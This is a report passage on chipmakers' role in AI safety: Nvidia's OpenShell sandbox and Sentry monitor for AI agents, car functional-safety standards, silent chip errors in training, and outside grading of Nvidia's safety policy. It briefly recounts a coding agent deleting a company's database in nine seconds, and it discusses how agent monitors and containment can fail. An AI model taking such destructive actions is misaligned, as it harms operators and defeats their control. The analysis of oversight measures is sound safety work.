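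A reaction time of a few milliseconds is short for an agent, since a model often needs seconds to produce its next step, but long for a network. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection can send about 6 megabytes in 5 milliseconds, and a password takes up less than 100 bytes. Sentry can therefore keep a password from leaving only if it inspects the message before sending it on. If it inspects a copy while the original travels, it will react too late. According to Nvidia's post, the AI models can work either way, so an operator has to decide which kinds of message are worth delaying for inspection.

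Tom's Hardware mentions a case from earlier in 2026 in which a coding agent running on Claude deleted a company's entire database in nine seconds. Sentry would have had plenty of time to react. But if the agent had permission to change the database, as coding agents often do, speed would not have helped unless a rule or classifier flagged the deletion as forbidden. Backups and narrower permissions would probably have helped more.

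Nvidia also claims that Sentry lets a system run up to 20% more agents, presumably because it moves security work off the main processor. Outsiders would need to test this claim too.

### Who uses it

More than 100 companies joined the launch, but many are partners that plan to support the platform, so the list is a poor guide to actual use. At its Washington conference, Nvidia named ten companies that it said had adopted OpenShell. It listed Anthropic separately, among companies "working with" Nvidia on the software.

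| Reported status | Companies | What the sources report |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted OpenShell, according to Nvidia | CrowdStrike, Databricks, EY, IBM, Nous Research, Palantir, Perplexity, Rockwell Automation, ServiceNow, Skild AI | Adoption, without the number of agents |
| Using the platform | SpaceXAI | Use with Cursor coding agents and Grok models |
| Finished a connection | Salesforce | Approval of agents' requests in Slack |
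| Integrating it | Anthropic, SAP, Scale AI, Red Hat | Work on their own agent products and platforms |
| Working with the October design | OpenAI, Meta, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services | Cooperation, with few details |
| Exploring it | BBVA, Santander | Interest in using it for agent safety and governance |

Anthropic's work is the most interesting because the company is integrating both OpenShell and BlueField with Claude Managed Agents, its service for running agents. A leading model developer evidently thinks controls from a hardware company could add something to its own. But the public descriptions are of work in progress, so Anthropic's customers may not yet have a hardware monitor watching their agents. Red Hat, which contributes to OpenShell's code, also describes the engineering work on its own platform as "underway".

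Cisco's *Enterprise Autonomous Agents* gives a more concrete example of how a company might use OpenShell. Inside the sandbox, a security agent reads a notice about a new vulnerability, works out which of a customer's devices have it and plans the repairs. Containing this agent makes sense because it needs to know a great deal about the customer's weak points. However, the example comes from a vendor and doesn't include a record of what the sandbox blocked.

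The list of partners has changed since September, when HotHardware noticed that AMD, Intel, Google, OpenAI and Meta were missing and attributed this to their competition with Nvidia in chips. On 21 October, Nvidia announced a larger version called the OpenShell Reference Architecture and named Google Cloud, OpenAI and Meta among the companies it was working with, so competition in chips didn't keep those three away for long. The announcement's summary did not name AMD or Intel.

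AMD and Intel could build something similar. AMD sells data processing units under the name Pensando, and Intel has comparable devices called infrastructure processing units. Neither company appears to have announced a monitor for AI agents like Sentry, though general security products that run on their devices could do part of the job. Sentry runs on Arm technology, since Arm designs the processor cores inside the BlueField-4, but Arm does not appear to have announced a comparable monitor of its own.

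### Objections to the platform

Tom's Hardware correctly objects that the platform does little to stop people who want to use capable models to do harm. The operator writes the permissions, so a thief who runs an open-weight model on his own machine can allow everything or leave OpenShell out. Containment protects the operator and the people around it from an agent that does something the operator didn't want, but it doesn't protect anyone from an operator who intends harm.

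Even a well-meaning operator can write bad rules. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA*, a German analysis, points out that the results depend on how operators configure their policies and on whether the monitor recognises bad behaviour. If the policy in the mail-server example had allowed connections to any supplier, both OpenShell and Sentry would have let the agent through, because both would have been enforcing the same mistaken rule.

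OpenShell can reduce this problem with a prover, a program that uses formal logic to check what a policy permits. An operator could ask whether any combination of permissions would let an agent read customer records and send data to the internet. The prover can find such a combination even when it is spread over so many rules that a person would miss it. But the operator has to think of the question, and a proof can't show that the agent needed access to the customer records.

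The commercial objection is that Huang treats runaway agents as an engineering problem that Nvidia sells products to solve. HotHardware reports that Sentry works only on Nvidia's own servers for now. Customers with AMD or Intel machines can therefore use the sandbox, which runs on the same machine as the agent, but not Sentry, the monitor that should survive if that machine is compromised. Customers who want the monitor, the most distinctive part of the platform, are tied to Nvidia.

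OpenShell is much harder to criticise on these grounds. Nvidia publishes its code under the Apache licence, which lets anyone use and change it, and it runs on both Arm processors and the x86 processors that Intel and AMD make. IT-Online's *Nvidia launches OpenShell reference architecture for safe agents* (2026) adds that the October design supports Linux and Windows, the three largest American clouds, and agents from several model developers. Operators can also add checks from other companies. VentureBeat describes a set-up in which CrowdStrike's software checks the agent inside the sandbox while Cisco's works at the edge of the network. Even Tower is built around Envoy, an open-source proxy, so a rival with its own data processing unit would have some existing code to build on.

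Depending on one supplier raises security questions as well as commercial ones. Kerravala (2026), in *Nvidia built the AI factory*, recalls that in 2025 the security company Wiz found a critical flaw in the Nvidia Container Toolkit, software that lets containers use Nvidia's accelerators. The flaw allowed a program to escape from its container. This is a good reason to want a second monitor outside the main machine, but also to hesitate before buying the machine, the sandbox and the monitor from the same company. Outside researchers can look for similar flaws in OpenShell's public code. Buyers of Sentry should want such researchers to test the finished system on a BlueField-4, including how fast it reacts and how often it stops an agent that has done nothing wrong.

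## Safety standards for chips in cars and robots, and for computing errors

Nobody outside Nvidia seems to have measured how reliably Sentry stops an agent. Carmakers expect much more evidence about a chip that controls steering. They want to know how often it could fail dangerously and to see the analysis behind that figure. This kind of safety is called functional safety, and it is the oldest of the four kinds described in the first section.

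### How ISO 26262 sets a target

ISO 26262 is the international functional-safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Engineers who follow it identify what could go wrong in the car before they look at any chip. They rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt people (severity), how often the car is in a situation where the hazard could cause harm (exposure), and how hard it would be for the driver or others to avoid that harm (controllability).

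Suppose a fault makes the power steering turn the wheels sharply on its own. At motorway speed this could kill someone, cars often travel at that speed, and fewer than 90% of drivers could correct it in time. The hazard gets the highest rating on all three scales, so the steering must meet level D, the strictest of four integrity levels. If between 90% and 99% of drivers could correct the fault, it would rate one step lower on controllability and the requirement would drop to level C.

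| Integrity level | Limit on dangerous hardware failures per billion hours | Share of single faults that the design must catch or make harmless |
|---|---|---|
| A | None | None |
| B | Below 100 (recommended) | 90% (recommended) |
| C | Below 100 | 97% |
| D | Below 10 | 99% |

Suppose a part would have 100 dangerous failures per billion hours if nothing checked it. If its safety features detect 99% of them in time for the car to react, 1 remains, which is below the level-D limit of 10. But the limit covers the whole steering function, so the sensors, power supply and motor together must stay within the remaining 9. Detecting only 95% would leave 5 failures, which is under the limit but would normally fall short of the separate 99% requirement.

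A million cars, each driven for 400 hours a year, would together be driven for 400 million hours. At the limit of 10 failures per billion hours, about four of the cars would have a dangerous steering failure each year. At 1 failure per billion hours, about two would have one every five years.

Chip designers use several methods to reach these figures. One is to run the same program on two cores and compare the results. The second core often runs a few clock cycles behind the first, so that a brief dip in voltage doesn't corrupt both in the same way. Duplicating a core roughly doubles the silicon it needs, so designers tend to reserve this method for the most critical parts of a chip. Error-correcting memory stores extra bits with the data, typically 8 for every 64, which let the chip repair one flipped bit and detect two. In a self-test, the chip feeds known patterns through its own circuits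 and checks the output, which finds permanent defects but can miss a momentary error.

ISO 26262 at first gave chip companies little guidance. IQPC's *Riccardo Mariani* (2018), a conference programme, describes the new Part 11 of the standard as an attempt to close those gaps. A chip designer usually doesn't know which car a chip will go into, so it assumes safety requirements and writes a manual of conditions that the carmaker must meet. For example, if the manual requires an external circuit to cut the power when the chip raises an alarm, the chip's failure figures are valid only in cars that have that circuit.

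### When the chip works and the model is wrong

The failure-rate targets apply to random hardware faults. Software mistakes aren't random in this sense, because the same input produces the same mistake every time. ISO 26262 deals with them by having engineers write down what the software must do, trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and test that code.

This method is harder to apply to neural networks because they learn to recognise pedestrians from examples, not written rules, and no particular weight corresponds to a requirement. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. American crash investigators found that its software had detected her more than five seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, because the design made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Two cores running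 that software would have produced the same output, so comparing them would not have revealed the error.

Another standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise when every part works as designed. It helps with cases like Uber's, but engineers still need a way to judge a trained model. According to exida (2025), a functional-safety consultancy, two of the problems are confirming that the training data covers all the conditions in which the car will operate and that people use the model only in situations that match the data. Training data collected in California, for example, may not include snow-covered stop signs.

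Two recent documents are meant to fill the gap. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), usually known as TR 5469, covers three uses of AI: inside a safety function, in equipment that a conventional safety function supervises, and as a tool for designing safety functions. Supervision is often the easiest of the three to justify. For example, a neural network could choose how a robot arm moves while an ordinary laser scanner cuts the power if anyone comes within a metre. The engineers then have to prove that the scanner works, which they know how to do, but not that the network does. Supervision works less well in a car, because stopping suddenly on a motorway can itself be dangerous.

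TR 5469 describes risks and methods but contains no requirements, so strictly speaking, no product can comply with it. Its successor, TS 22440, is to have three parts. Part 1 is titled "Requirements", and the other two will contain guidance and examples. The committee registered Part 1 in May 2024, and voting on a draft of the examples closed in April 2026. exida expects the material to enter the next version of IEC 61508, the general industrial standard from which ISO 26262 derives.

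ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, serves the same purpose for road vehicles. Under it, a carmaker sets safety requirements for the model, analyses gaps and errors in its training data, and keeps monitoring it on the road. The carmaker then has to argue, with evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. But the document has no equivalent of the limit of 10 failures per billion hours, so two competent assessors could reach different conclusions about the same car.

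### Who led the writing

Nvidia employees have played a large part in this work. Riccardo Mariani, the company's head of industry safety, was project leader for TR 5469 and now leads TS 22440, according to NVIDIA's *Riccardo Mariani*. He also chairs the joint group on AI and functional safety responsible for both, and helps lead the maintenance of IEC 61508. University of Bologna's *Architecting Autonomous Driving Systems with AI* notes that he previously held Intel's top functional-safety post, and before that was chief technology officer of Yogitech, a functional-safety specialist. Mark Costin, another Nvidia engineer, led the American delegation to the group that wrote ISO/PAS 8800 and is the international lead for Part 10 of ISO 26262, according to AutoSens' *Mark Costin*.

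A project leader organises the drafting and settles comments but can't impose a text, because national standards bodies vote on it. The published documents don't attribute individual clauses to anyone, so it is hard to tell which ideas came from Nvidia. Still, leading a project is a much larger contribution than signing a pledge. Most chatbot developers would have struggled to do it, since few have built equipment whose failure can kill people. AMD, Arm and Qualcomm all sell processors for cars, but their staff don't appear to have led the drafting of any of these AI documents.

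### Nvidia's inspection laboratory

Mariani also runs Halos, Nvidia's safety programme for cars and robots. It combines hardware and software with a laboratory that inspects products other companies build to work with Nvidia's. The ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB), an American organisation that checks the competence of inspectors and certifiers, accredited the laboratory in January 2025. ANAB (2025) reports that it extended the accreditation that June to cover industrial, robotic and agricultural machines.

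ANAB (2026) presented the laboratory as an advance in independent assurance. Its executive director, Doug Leonard, argued that a safety evaluation means little unless the evaluators can show they are competent and impartial. But ANAB's *Certificate of Accreditation* (2025) classes the laboratory as a "Type C (second party) body". The accreditation standard reserves Type A for inspectors with no stake in the products they examine. A Type C inspector can belong to a company that designs or sells such products, as long as safeguards keep inspection separate from that work. The laboratory is therefore not independent of Nvidia, although ANAB is.

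The certificate also shows that the laboratory works by reviewing documents. For most car products, it compares them with Nvidia's own safety manuals, which are based on ISO 26262 and other standards. This is useful because a carmaker that ignores the conditions in a chip's manual can't rely on the chip's failure figures, and Nvidia is well placed to spot such a mistake. For AI, the laboratory compares documents directly with ISO/PAS 8800 and TR 5469. Nvidia employees helped lead the development of both. Since TR 5469 has no requirements, passing an inspection against it must depend heavily on the inspector's judgement.

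NVIDIA says the laboratory's report and certificate can serve as evidence in a later application for a product's final certification or regulatory approval. *Reynolds and Moore and RMAI Join NVIDIA Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab* describes RMAI, which validates AI models for safety uses, as one of several independent certification bodies that accept the laboratory's findings. It therefore matters a great deal whether those bodies repeat any of the laboratory's work. The laboratory's current accreditation expires on 2 January 2027 unless ANAB renews it.

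Cars and robots also need an operating system, and many companies would like to use Linux. Thousands of people have contributed to Linux without following the kind of process that ISO 26262 expects, which makes it hard to certify. The ELISA project, which the Linux Foundation started in February 2019, develops shared methods and tools to help companies certify Linux. Nvidia joined about two years later. In February 2026 it moved to the top membership tier, alongside Boeing and Red Hat, according to ELISA Project's *Enabling Linux in Safety Applications (ELISA) Project Expands Premier Membership with NVIDIA* (2026). Arm and Huawei are ordinary members. Intel was a member in earlier years but is not on the 2026 list.

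Membership in the ELISA Project mostly requires money, but Nvidia also contributes engineers. ELISA Project's *Recap* (2026) records that one of them, Alessandro Carminati, presented the project's annual update on safety-critical Linux features. A company that uses ELISA's methods still has to show that its own product is safe.

### Chips that get their sums wrong

Data centres are prone to silent data corruption, a hardware problem that car engineers would recognise, in which a defective chip returns a wrong result without any error signal and the software carries on as if the result were right. Meta's engineers described the problem in detail in *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, 2021). In their best-known case, a processor calculated 1.1 to the power of 53 as 0, when the answer is about 156. The program took the 0 to be the size of a file and skipped the file, so rows went missing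 from a database.

Meta (2025) puts the fault rate at about one per thousand devices and attributes this to the density of circuits in modern accelerators. At that rate, a training run on 16,000 accelerators would have an expected 16 faulty chips (16,000 × 1/1,000). If faults are independent, the chance of having none is about one in nine million.

Records from Meta and ByteDance give a rough check on how often chips silently corrupt data during training. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 model on about 16,000 H100s and had 419 unplanned interruptions in 54 days. It attributed 6 of them to silent data corruption, according to the company breakdown that Lockwood reproduces. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours of monitored training at ByteDance. Meta's run took about 20.7 million GPU-hours, so at ByteDance's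 rate about 8 of its GPUs would be faulty. The figures are not directly comparable, because Meta counted interruptions rather than chips and ByteDance had already removed GPUs that failed its tests. But they suggest that companies should expect several faulty chips in a large training run.

ByteDance's record of 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million hours works out to about 370 per billion hours, which is 37 times the level-D limit for a car's whole steering system. A data-centre GPU doesn't have to meet that limit, and most of its errors endanger nobody. Even so, the gap shows that the arithmetic behind a large AI model gets much less checking than a car's steering calculations.

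These faulty chips are hard to find because they work correctly nearly all the time. Lei and colleagues trained a small model 50 times on one faulty GPU, and only one run went wrong. Another GPU passed every test after a reboot, then failed again a month later. The chip vendor's diagnostic program takes hours and caught only 2 of 8 faulty machines, although all eight had passed earlier screening and so were probably difficult cases. One fault flipped a bit in memory without triggering the error correction that should have caught it. ByteDance's software detected all eight machines by checking calculations during training, and it slowed production training by 0.86%.

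### Damage to training and to test results

A fault can produce a value that isn't a valid number, which then spreads from one accelerator to the rest and can halt the training run. But only 3 of ByteDance's 18 incidents caused a visible failure. In the other 15, training appeared to continue normally.

For *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), Ma, Pei and colleagues obtained 15 machines that a cloud company had withdrawn for silent errors. They trained identical models on each faulty machine and on a healthy one. The errors in the gradients, the corrections that training applies to the weights, were small, at most 5.1% of the size of the true gradient. During training from scratch, the loss (the usual measure of a model's mistakes) was almost the same on every machine, but the weights on the faulty machines drifted steadily away from those on the healthy one.

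Computing errors can change a model's weights without making the model worse. When the researchers trained an existing model further to answer multiple-choice questions, most of the faulty machines produced models about as accurate as the healthy machine's. The faults changed the models' answers no more than shuffling the training data in a different order did. But on one faulty machine the loss jumped near the end of training, and the resulting model scored 0% on a test where the healthy machine's model scored 91%.

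A computing error that barely changes the loss can do more lasting damage than one that makes it jump. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, deliberately corrupted different parts of the calculation in two small models. Many of the faults that caused the biggest immediate jumps had effects that faded as training continued. Faults in the step that determines which earlier words the model attends to barely showed in the loss at first but left the most lasting damage. A developer who watches only the loss could therefore miss the most damaging faults. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, instead check for suspicious changes to the weights and repeat the latest training step when they find one. This worked on models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, which are tiny by current standards.

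Faulty chips can also corrupt a finished model's answers, and therefore the results of a safety test. An evaluator would investigate a score of 0% but could mistake a two-point drop for ordinary variation. Repeating the test on different machines is the simplest protection. Attestation doesn't detect these faults, because a defective chip can load the right software and sign an accurate report about it. Silent errors could also make an honest developer look dishonest under Shavit's proposal for checking training runs, because an inspector who repeated part of the training on working chips would get different weights.

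### What the industry does about faulty chips

The largest buyers of chips, rather than the chipmakers, brought computing errors to public attention. Computer Architecture Today credits Meta and Google with publishing what they found in their own data centres and persuading other companies to join them. AMD and Intel have since released open test frameworks.

Meta, Google, Microsoft, AMD, Arm, Intel and Nvidia now work together through the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares designs for data-centre equipment. Parthasarathy (2024), in *Computing’s Hidden Menace*, announced a call for research on finding faults faster and on designing chips that resist them. The companies reviewed 19 proposals from universities, according to Open Compute Project's *OCP’s Server Resilience Initiative SDC Academic Research Awards Announced*, and Meta says they funded six. Semiconductor Engineering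 describes a later white paper, written by staff from Nvidia, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies, that still treats the problem as unsolved. (The article promotes a company that sells chip monitoring, but this agrees with ByteDance's findings.)

Lei and colleagues found no errors in communication between machines, and suggest that this is because those links have several layers of checking, while the arithmetic circuits have fewer. Only the chip's designer, not the model developer, can add checks inside those circuits. The checks would take up space that could otherwise be used to make the chip faster, so customers would have to want them enough to pay for them.

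### What could carry over to general-purpose models

A numerical target would be easy to apply to accelerators. A buyer could set a limit on silent errors per billion accelerator-hours, and monitoring like ByteDance's could show whether the chips met it. Nvidia, AMD and Intel don't appear to publish a silent-error rate for their accelerators.

It is much harder to set a target for a chatbot's behavior than for a steering system, which has one job and a short list of hazards, because people use a chatbot for almost anything. Test results are also weaker evidence of safety than they seem. If a model gives no dangerous answers to 10,000 randomly chosen requests, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a service that received a million such requests a day would give about 300 dangerous answers daily. Even that estimate assumes that users'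 requests resemble the test requests. Radiation flips bits at random, but an attacker can keep rewording a request until the model gives a dangerous answer.

Independent assessment is easier to carry over to AI, though the car industry's version is weaker than its reputation suggests. ISO 26262 requires independent reviewers for level D, but they can work in another department of the same company. Many firms hire outside assessors anyway because their customers insist. Accreditation, in which a body such as ANAB checks the assessors themselves, may be more useful to copy. The planned Standards Authority could do the same for the auditors required by the White House accord. Those auditors would still need precise criteria to check against, which can take a long time to write even for a narrow field, as TR 5469 did.

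Liability gives the standards much of their force in the car industry. American law doesn't require carmakers to follow ISO 26262, but a company that ignored it would struggle to defend itself in court after a fatal crash. A European Union directive that member countries must adopt by 9 December 2026 extends product liability to software, so people can claim compensation if a defect in it injures them. The directive exempts free open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but it is unclear whether Nvidia could use this exemption for Nemotron.

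None of this would make a chipmaker responsible for most of the harm people fear from general-purpose models. If a patient dies because a faulty accelerator corrupted a medical system's answer, the family might have a claim against the chipmaker, but an accelerator that correctly runs a model that writes an exploit is not defective.

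## How outside observers judge chipmakers' participation

A chipmaker's reputation can suffer even where it has no legal liability, depending partly on how outsiders judge its safety work against their idea of good practice. Several groups now grade AI companies this way, but as model developers. Among companies that mainly sell chips, only Nvidia appears to have received a detailed grade, which was for a policy about its models.

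### Nvidia's frontier safety policy

Nvidia agreed to publish a frontier safety policy when it signed the Seoul commitments. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) sets out the version in force since August 2025, which Nvidia doesn't appear to have revised.

Nvidia's staff give each AI product a risk level from MR1 to MR5, which determines how much scrutiny it gets. They rate the product's purpose, capabilities and autonomy, and the highest rating becomes its level.

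| Level | Example of something that reaches it | What Nvidia requires |
|---|---|---|
| MR1 | Software that counts stock in a shop | Engineers record the test results |
| MR2 | Text generation | The same |
| MR3 | Software that helps an automated vehicle see | Engineers record safeguards and test results, with periodic reviews |
| MR4 | A product for defence, or an autonomous agent that a person oversees | A detailed risk assessment and approval from the head of the business unit |
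| MR5 | A model with a "wide-variety of undefined capabilities", or an agent that acts without the user's approval | A detailed risk assessment and approval from an independent committee, such as Nvidia's AI ethics committee |

Nemotron is hard to classify. Text generation is an MR2 capability, a wide variety of "distinct" capabilities is MR4, and a wide variety of "undefined" ones is MR5. The decision could rest with the engineers who built the model or with the ethics committee, depending on which description the staff choose.

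Nvidia always rates frontier models MR5, but it defines them narrowly, as general-purpose models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models. A Nemotron model that only matched OpenAI's best would not count, even if it could help an amateur make a nerve agent. Nvidia wrote in the policy that it was not developing any frontier models, but it has since announced Nemotron 4 and signed an accord on "frontier responsibilities", so the statement may need updating.

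The policy lists four hazards that a frontier model might present: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and large-scale discrimination. It doesn't list loss of control, although greater autonomy raises a product's risk level.

If a model shows frontier capabilities before release, Nvidia will at first give only essential staff access to the weights. It will also limit how far people can use its retraining software to weaken the model's refusals. If people misuse a model after release, Nvidia may return to an earlier version, withdraw the model or, as a last resort, delete it. Nvidia says its risk teams have the authority to intervene in development schedules and product launches.

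Nvidia's policy falls short of the Seoul commitments, under which signatories are supposed to define in advance the point at which a risk becomes intolerable. The policy mentions pausing development "when necessary" but doesn't name a test result that would make a pause compulsory.

### The arithmetic behind a risk score

For a detailed assessment, Nvidia's engineers give each hazard a score:

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

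Frequency runs from 1 to 4, and each of the other factors is 0.5, 1 or 2. A hazard gets more points if it is harder to detect or predict. The lowest possible score is 1 × 1 × 1 = 1, and the highest is 4 × 4 × 4 = 64.

Nvidia's worked example is a model that can spread disinformation. Its initial score is 49, and three safeguards reduce it to 5. The scale can't produce 49, but it can produce 48, for a hazard that is frequent (4), intermittent (1), instantaneous (2), hidden (2) and random (2), since 4 × (1 + 2) × (2 + 2) = 48. If a filter on harmful prompts lowers the frequency score to 1, a limit on requests lowers the onset score to 1 and a hidden watermark lowers the detectability score to 0.5, the result is 1 × (1 + 1) × (0.5 + 2) = 5.

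Most of that improvement comes from assuming that the filter works very well. If it cuts the frequency only from 4 to 3, the final score is 15. Anyone who runs a downloaded copy can also leave out the filter and the limit on requests, which returns the score to 30 even if the watermark survives. Nvidia acknowledges in the policy that it has fewer ways to reduce risk once a model can be downloaded.

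A worse problem is that the formula leaves out the number of people harmed. Severity depends only on how long the harm lasts and how suddenly it starts. A hazard with a very low probability therefore can't score above 16 (1 × 4 × 4), even if it would kill millions. A chatbot that often gives people the wrong bus times could get the same score if the mistakes were intermittent, fairly quick and moderately hard to detect and predict (4 × 2 × 2). This matters a lot because Nvidia intends the scores mainly for comparing risks. The approach seems much better suited to ordinary product faults, which engineers can count, than to the rare disasters that the Seoul commitments address.

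The policy covers Nvidia's models and AI systems. It sets no rules for selling GPUs, which it mentions mainly as a way to test models faster.

### Keeping track of who has published

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, an early outside proposal for judging these policies, appeared in September 2024, when only four companies had published a safety framework and another 13 had promised to. It proposed seven criteria with grades from A to F, but didn't apply them to any company.

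Observers can most easily check whether a signatory has published a policy. An early version of METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, included Nvidia among seven signatories that had not. METR later moved Nvidia to the published group, leaving six without a published policy: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. In all, 12 of the 20 companies that signed have published a policy.

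The remaining two signatories are IBM, which has summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, which has published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR lists both separately and counts neither document as a framework for severe risks. Samsung is the only big chip company besides Nvidia to have signed, so readers have no equivalent policy from another chipmaker to compare with Nvidia's.

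METR warns readers not to treat inclusion on its published list as an endorsement. It has also published a comparison of the elements that the companies' policies share, such as thresholds for dangerous capabilities and security for model weights, but it doesn't grade the policies, so a company with a weak one can still be listed.

### How SaferAI marked the policy

SaferAI, a risk-management nonprofit, grades AI companies' safety policies. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* ("Companies'" instead of "Providers'" in an earlier edition), Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed all 12 published policies against 65 criteria. They adapted the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have managed serious risks for decades.

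A policy could score from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment on each criterion. One researcher marked most of the criteria, another marked those on governance, and two more then checked the results. A company lost marks for writing that it "may" do something rather than that it "will".

| Area | Nvidia | Median of the 12 companies | Score from copying the best commitment on every criterion |
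|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 14% | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting thresholds | 11% | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 14% | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 23% | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 16% | 18% | 54% |

Nvidia came joint eighth with xAI. Anthropic scored highest, at only 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon, which design accelerators themselves or through a parent company, scored 20%, 18% and 18%, but these scores also reflect their policies on models.

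Nvidia did best on risk culture, where its 75% was the highest score of any company. The score was based on Nvidia's statements that it makes attention to risk part of engineers' daily work, interviews them about early warning signs and holds regular safety drills. It also got 50%, again the highest score, for having teams that manage risk and can intervene in decisions. But it got 0% for internal audit, and the researchers found little use of outside experts to check its methods or repeat its tests.

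These marks are based on what a company has written, a limitation that Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. A company can get full credit for describing safety drills it never holds, and it gets none for excellent drills it doesn't mention. They also point out that a company without the most capable models may find it easier to publish ambitious commitments, because it is less likely to have to act on them. That could apply to Nvidia.

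Another reason for some caution is that SaferAI helped G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, write the policy that came third. The researchers disclose this and publish their reasons for every mark, so readers can check whether they were generous. Their summary of Nvidia's results lists a "robust risk modeling methodology" as a strength and "lacking risk modeling" as a weakness. They may have meant that Nvidia describes a method without publishing the scenarios it produces, but the wording shows how much the marks depend on judgement.

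### An index without chipmakers

The best-known ranking is the *AI Safety Index* from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. The July 2026 edition covers nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. It does not cover Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Qualcomm or Arm.

The institute's index covers companies that have released the most capable models, or that did so in the past and are still investing in new ones. The institute used a public leaderboard from April 2026 as a guide and included at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. Nvidia supplies chips to several of the ranked companies but is not ranked itself, evidently because its Nemotron models did not qualify it.

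Seven independent experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, graded evidence on 37 indicators in six areas. Each expert graded only the areas they knew about and decided how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged their grades. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI got a C, as did Google DeepMind, whose grade did not take Google's accelerators into account. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

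About ten of the 37 indicators could apply unchanged to a company that sold chips but trained no models. They cover corporate structure, whistleblower protection (three indicators), military work, support for outside safety research, lobbying, executives' openness about extreme risks, whether the company answered the institute's own survey, and whether it signed a 2025 statement against developing superintelligence. Nvidia would probably get some credit for its $250 million of computing for British researchers, but not for Jensen Huang's estimate of a 0% chance of catastrophe by 2030.

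Some of these indicators also measure whether a company agrees with the institute, which organised the statement on superintelligence. Huang could fairly complain if Nvidia lost marks for declining to sign the statement. He would have less reason to complain about marks lost on whistleblowing, because good practice there doesn't depend on views about superintelligence.

### What a chipmaker's scorecard might measure

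When Nvidia joined the Seoul commitments, MLex described it as "principally a hardware developer", which makes it hard to assess with a rubric designed for model developers. Both SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute reward a company for testing its models for dangerous capabilities and for deciding carefully when to release them. A chipmaker could build excellent attestation into every accelerator, or sell accelerators to a known smuggler, without changing its score.

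Companies get credit for a board committee under SaferAI's rubric only if their policy on frontier models describes the committee and it oversees risks from those models. Nvidia's new board committee covers national security and export control, so the company's largest known change in governance this year would leave its 16% score unchanged.

No organisation appears to publish a scorecard for AI chipmakers, but some have proposed or used parts of one. The RAND and CNAS reports on hardware-enabled mechanisms examine what chips would need to enforce rules on their use. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Lennart Heim, Tim Fist, Janet Egan and colleagues, 2024) proposes that companies that rent out computing should secure AI systems, keep records, verify what customers do and act against those who break rules. A grader could adapt the duties on security and record-keeping to chipmakers, though a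 company that sells a chip knows much less about its use than one that rents it out.

In 2024 the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations examined how AMD, Analog Devices, Intel and Texas Instruments tried to keep their products out of Russian weapons. The inquiry mostly concerned ordinary chips, but the same questions apply to accelerators. Investigators can ask, for example, how well a company knows its distributors and what it does when one of its chips turns up somewhere it shouldn't.

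A scorecard could also include figures that chipmakers mostly don't publish at present:

- the share of accelerators sold in the past year that support attestation
- the share covered by a location check, and the number that stopped responding
- the rate of silent computing errors
- the time the company takes to repair a reported security flaw
- the results of independent tests of its monitors for AI agents

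Outside graders could directly test some of the protection that chips give model weights. Anyone can rent an accelerator for a few dollars an hour and check whether its attestation works, even though outsiders can't attend meetings of Nvidia's ethics committee. By contrast, the Future of Life Institute says it can't assess how much developers spend on protecting model weights, because they rarely disclose it.

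The scorecard would still involve political choices. For example, graders would disagree about whether to reward a chip for hiding everything from the cloud company, since this protects privacy but also hinders monitoring.

### Who sits on the standards committees

Grades have little effect on what goes into a technical standard, because committees write it and many of their members work for companies that will have to follow it. Campaigners have paid particular attention to JTC 21, the European committee that writes standards for the EU's AI Act. Its work has unusual legal weight because a company that follows an officially listed standard is presumed compliant.

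In *Bias Baked In* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that investigates lobbying, found that 55% of the committee's 143 members came from companies or consultancies and 9% from civil society. It highlighted American companies such as Microsoft, IBM, Amazon and Google. All four design some chips, but none is mainly a chip seller, and the headline figures don't separate chipmakers from other companies.

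A count of members is weak evidence of influence. Some members hardly contribute, a consultant may be working for a charity, and national standards bodies have the final vote. To show that companies had changed a standard in their favor, a researcher would need to trace particular clauses to the people who proposed them, which is rarely possible from published standards.

Older research on telecommunications provides better evidence that companies benefit from taking part. Rudi Bekkers, René Bongard and Alessandro Nuvolari (2011) studied patents that companies claimed were essential to a third-generation mobile phone standard. They found that a company's involvement in writing the standard predicted such claims better than the technical value of the patent did. An essential patent is valuable because every company that follows the standard needs a licence for it.

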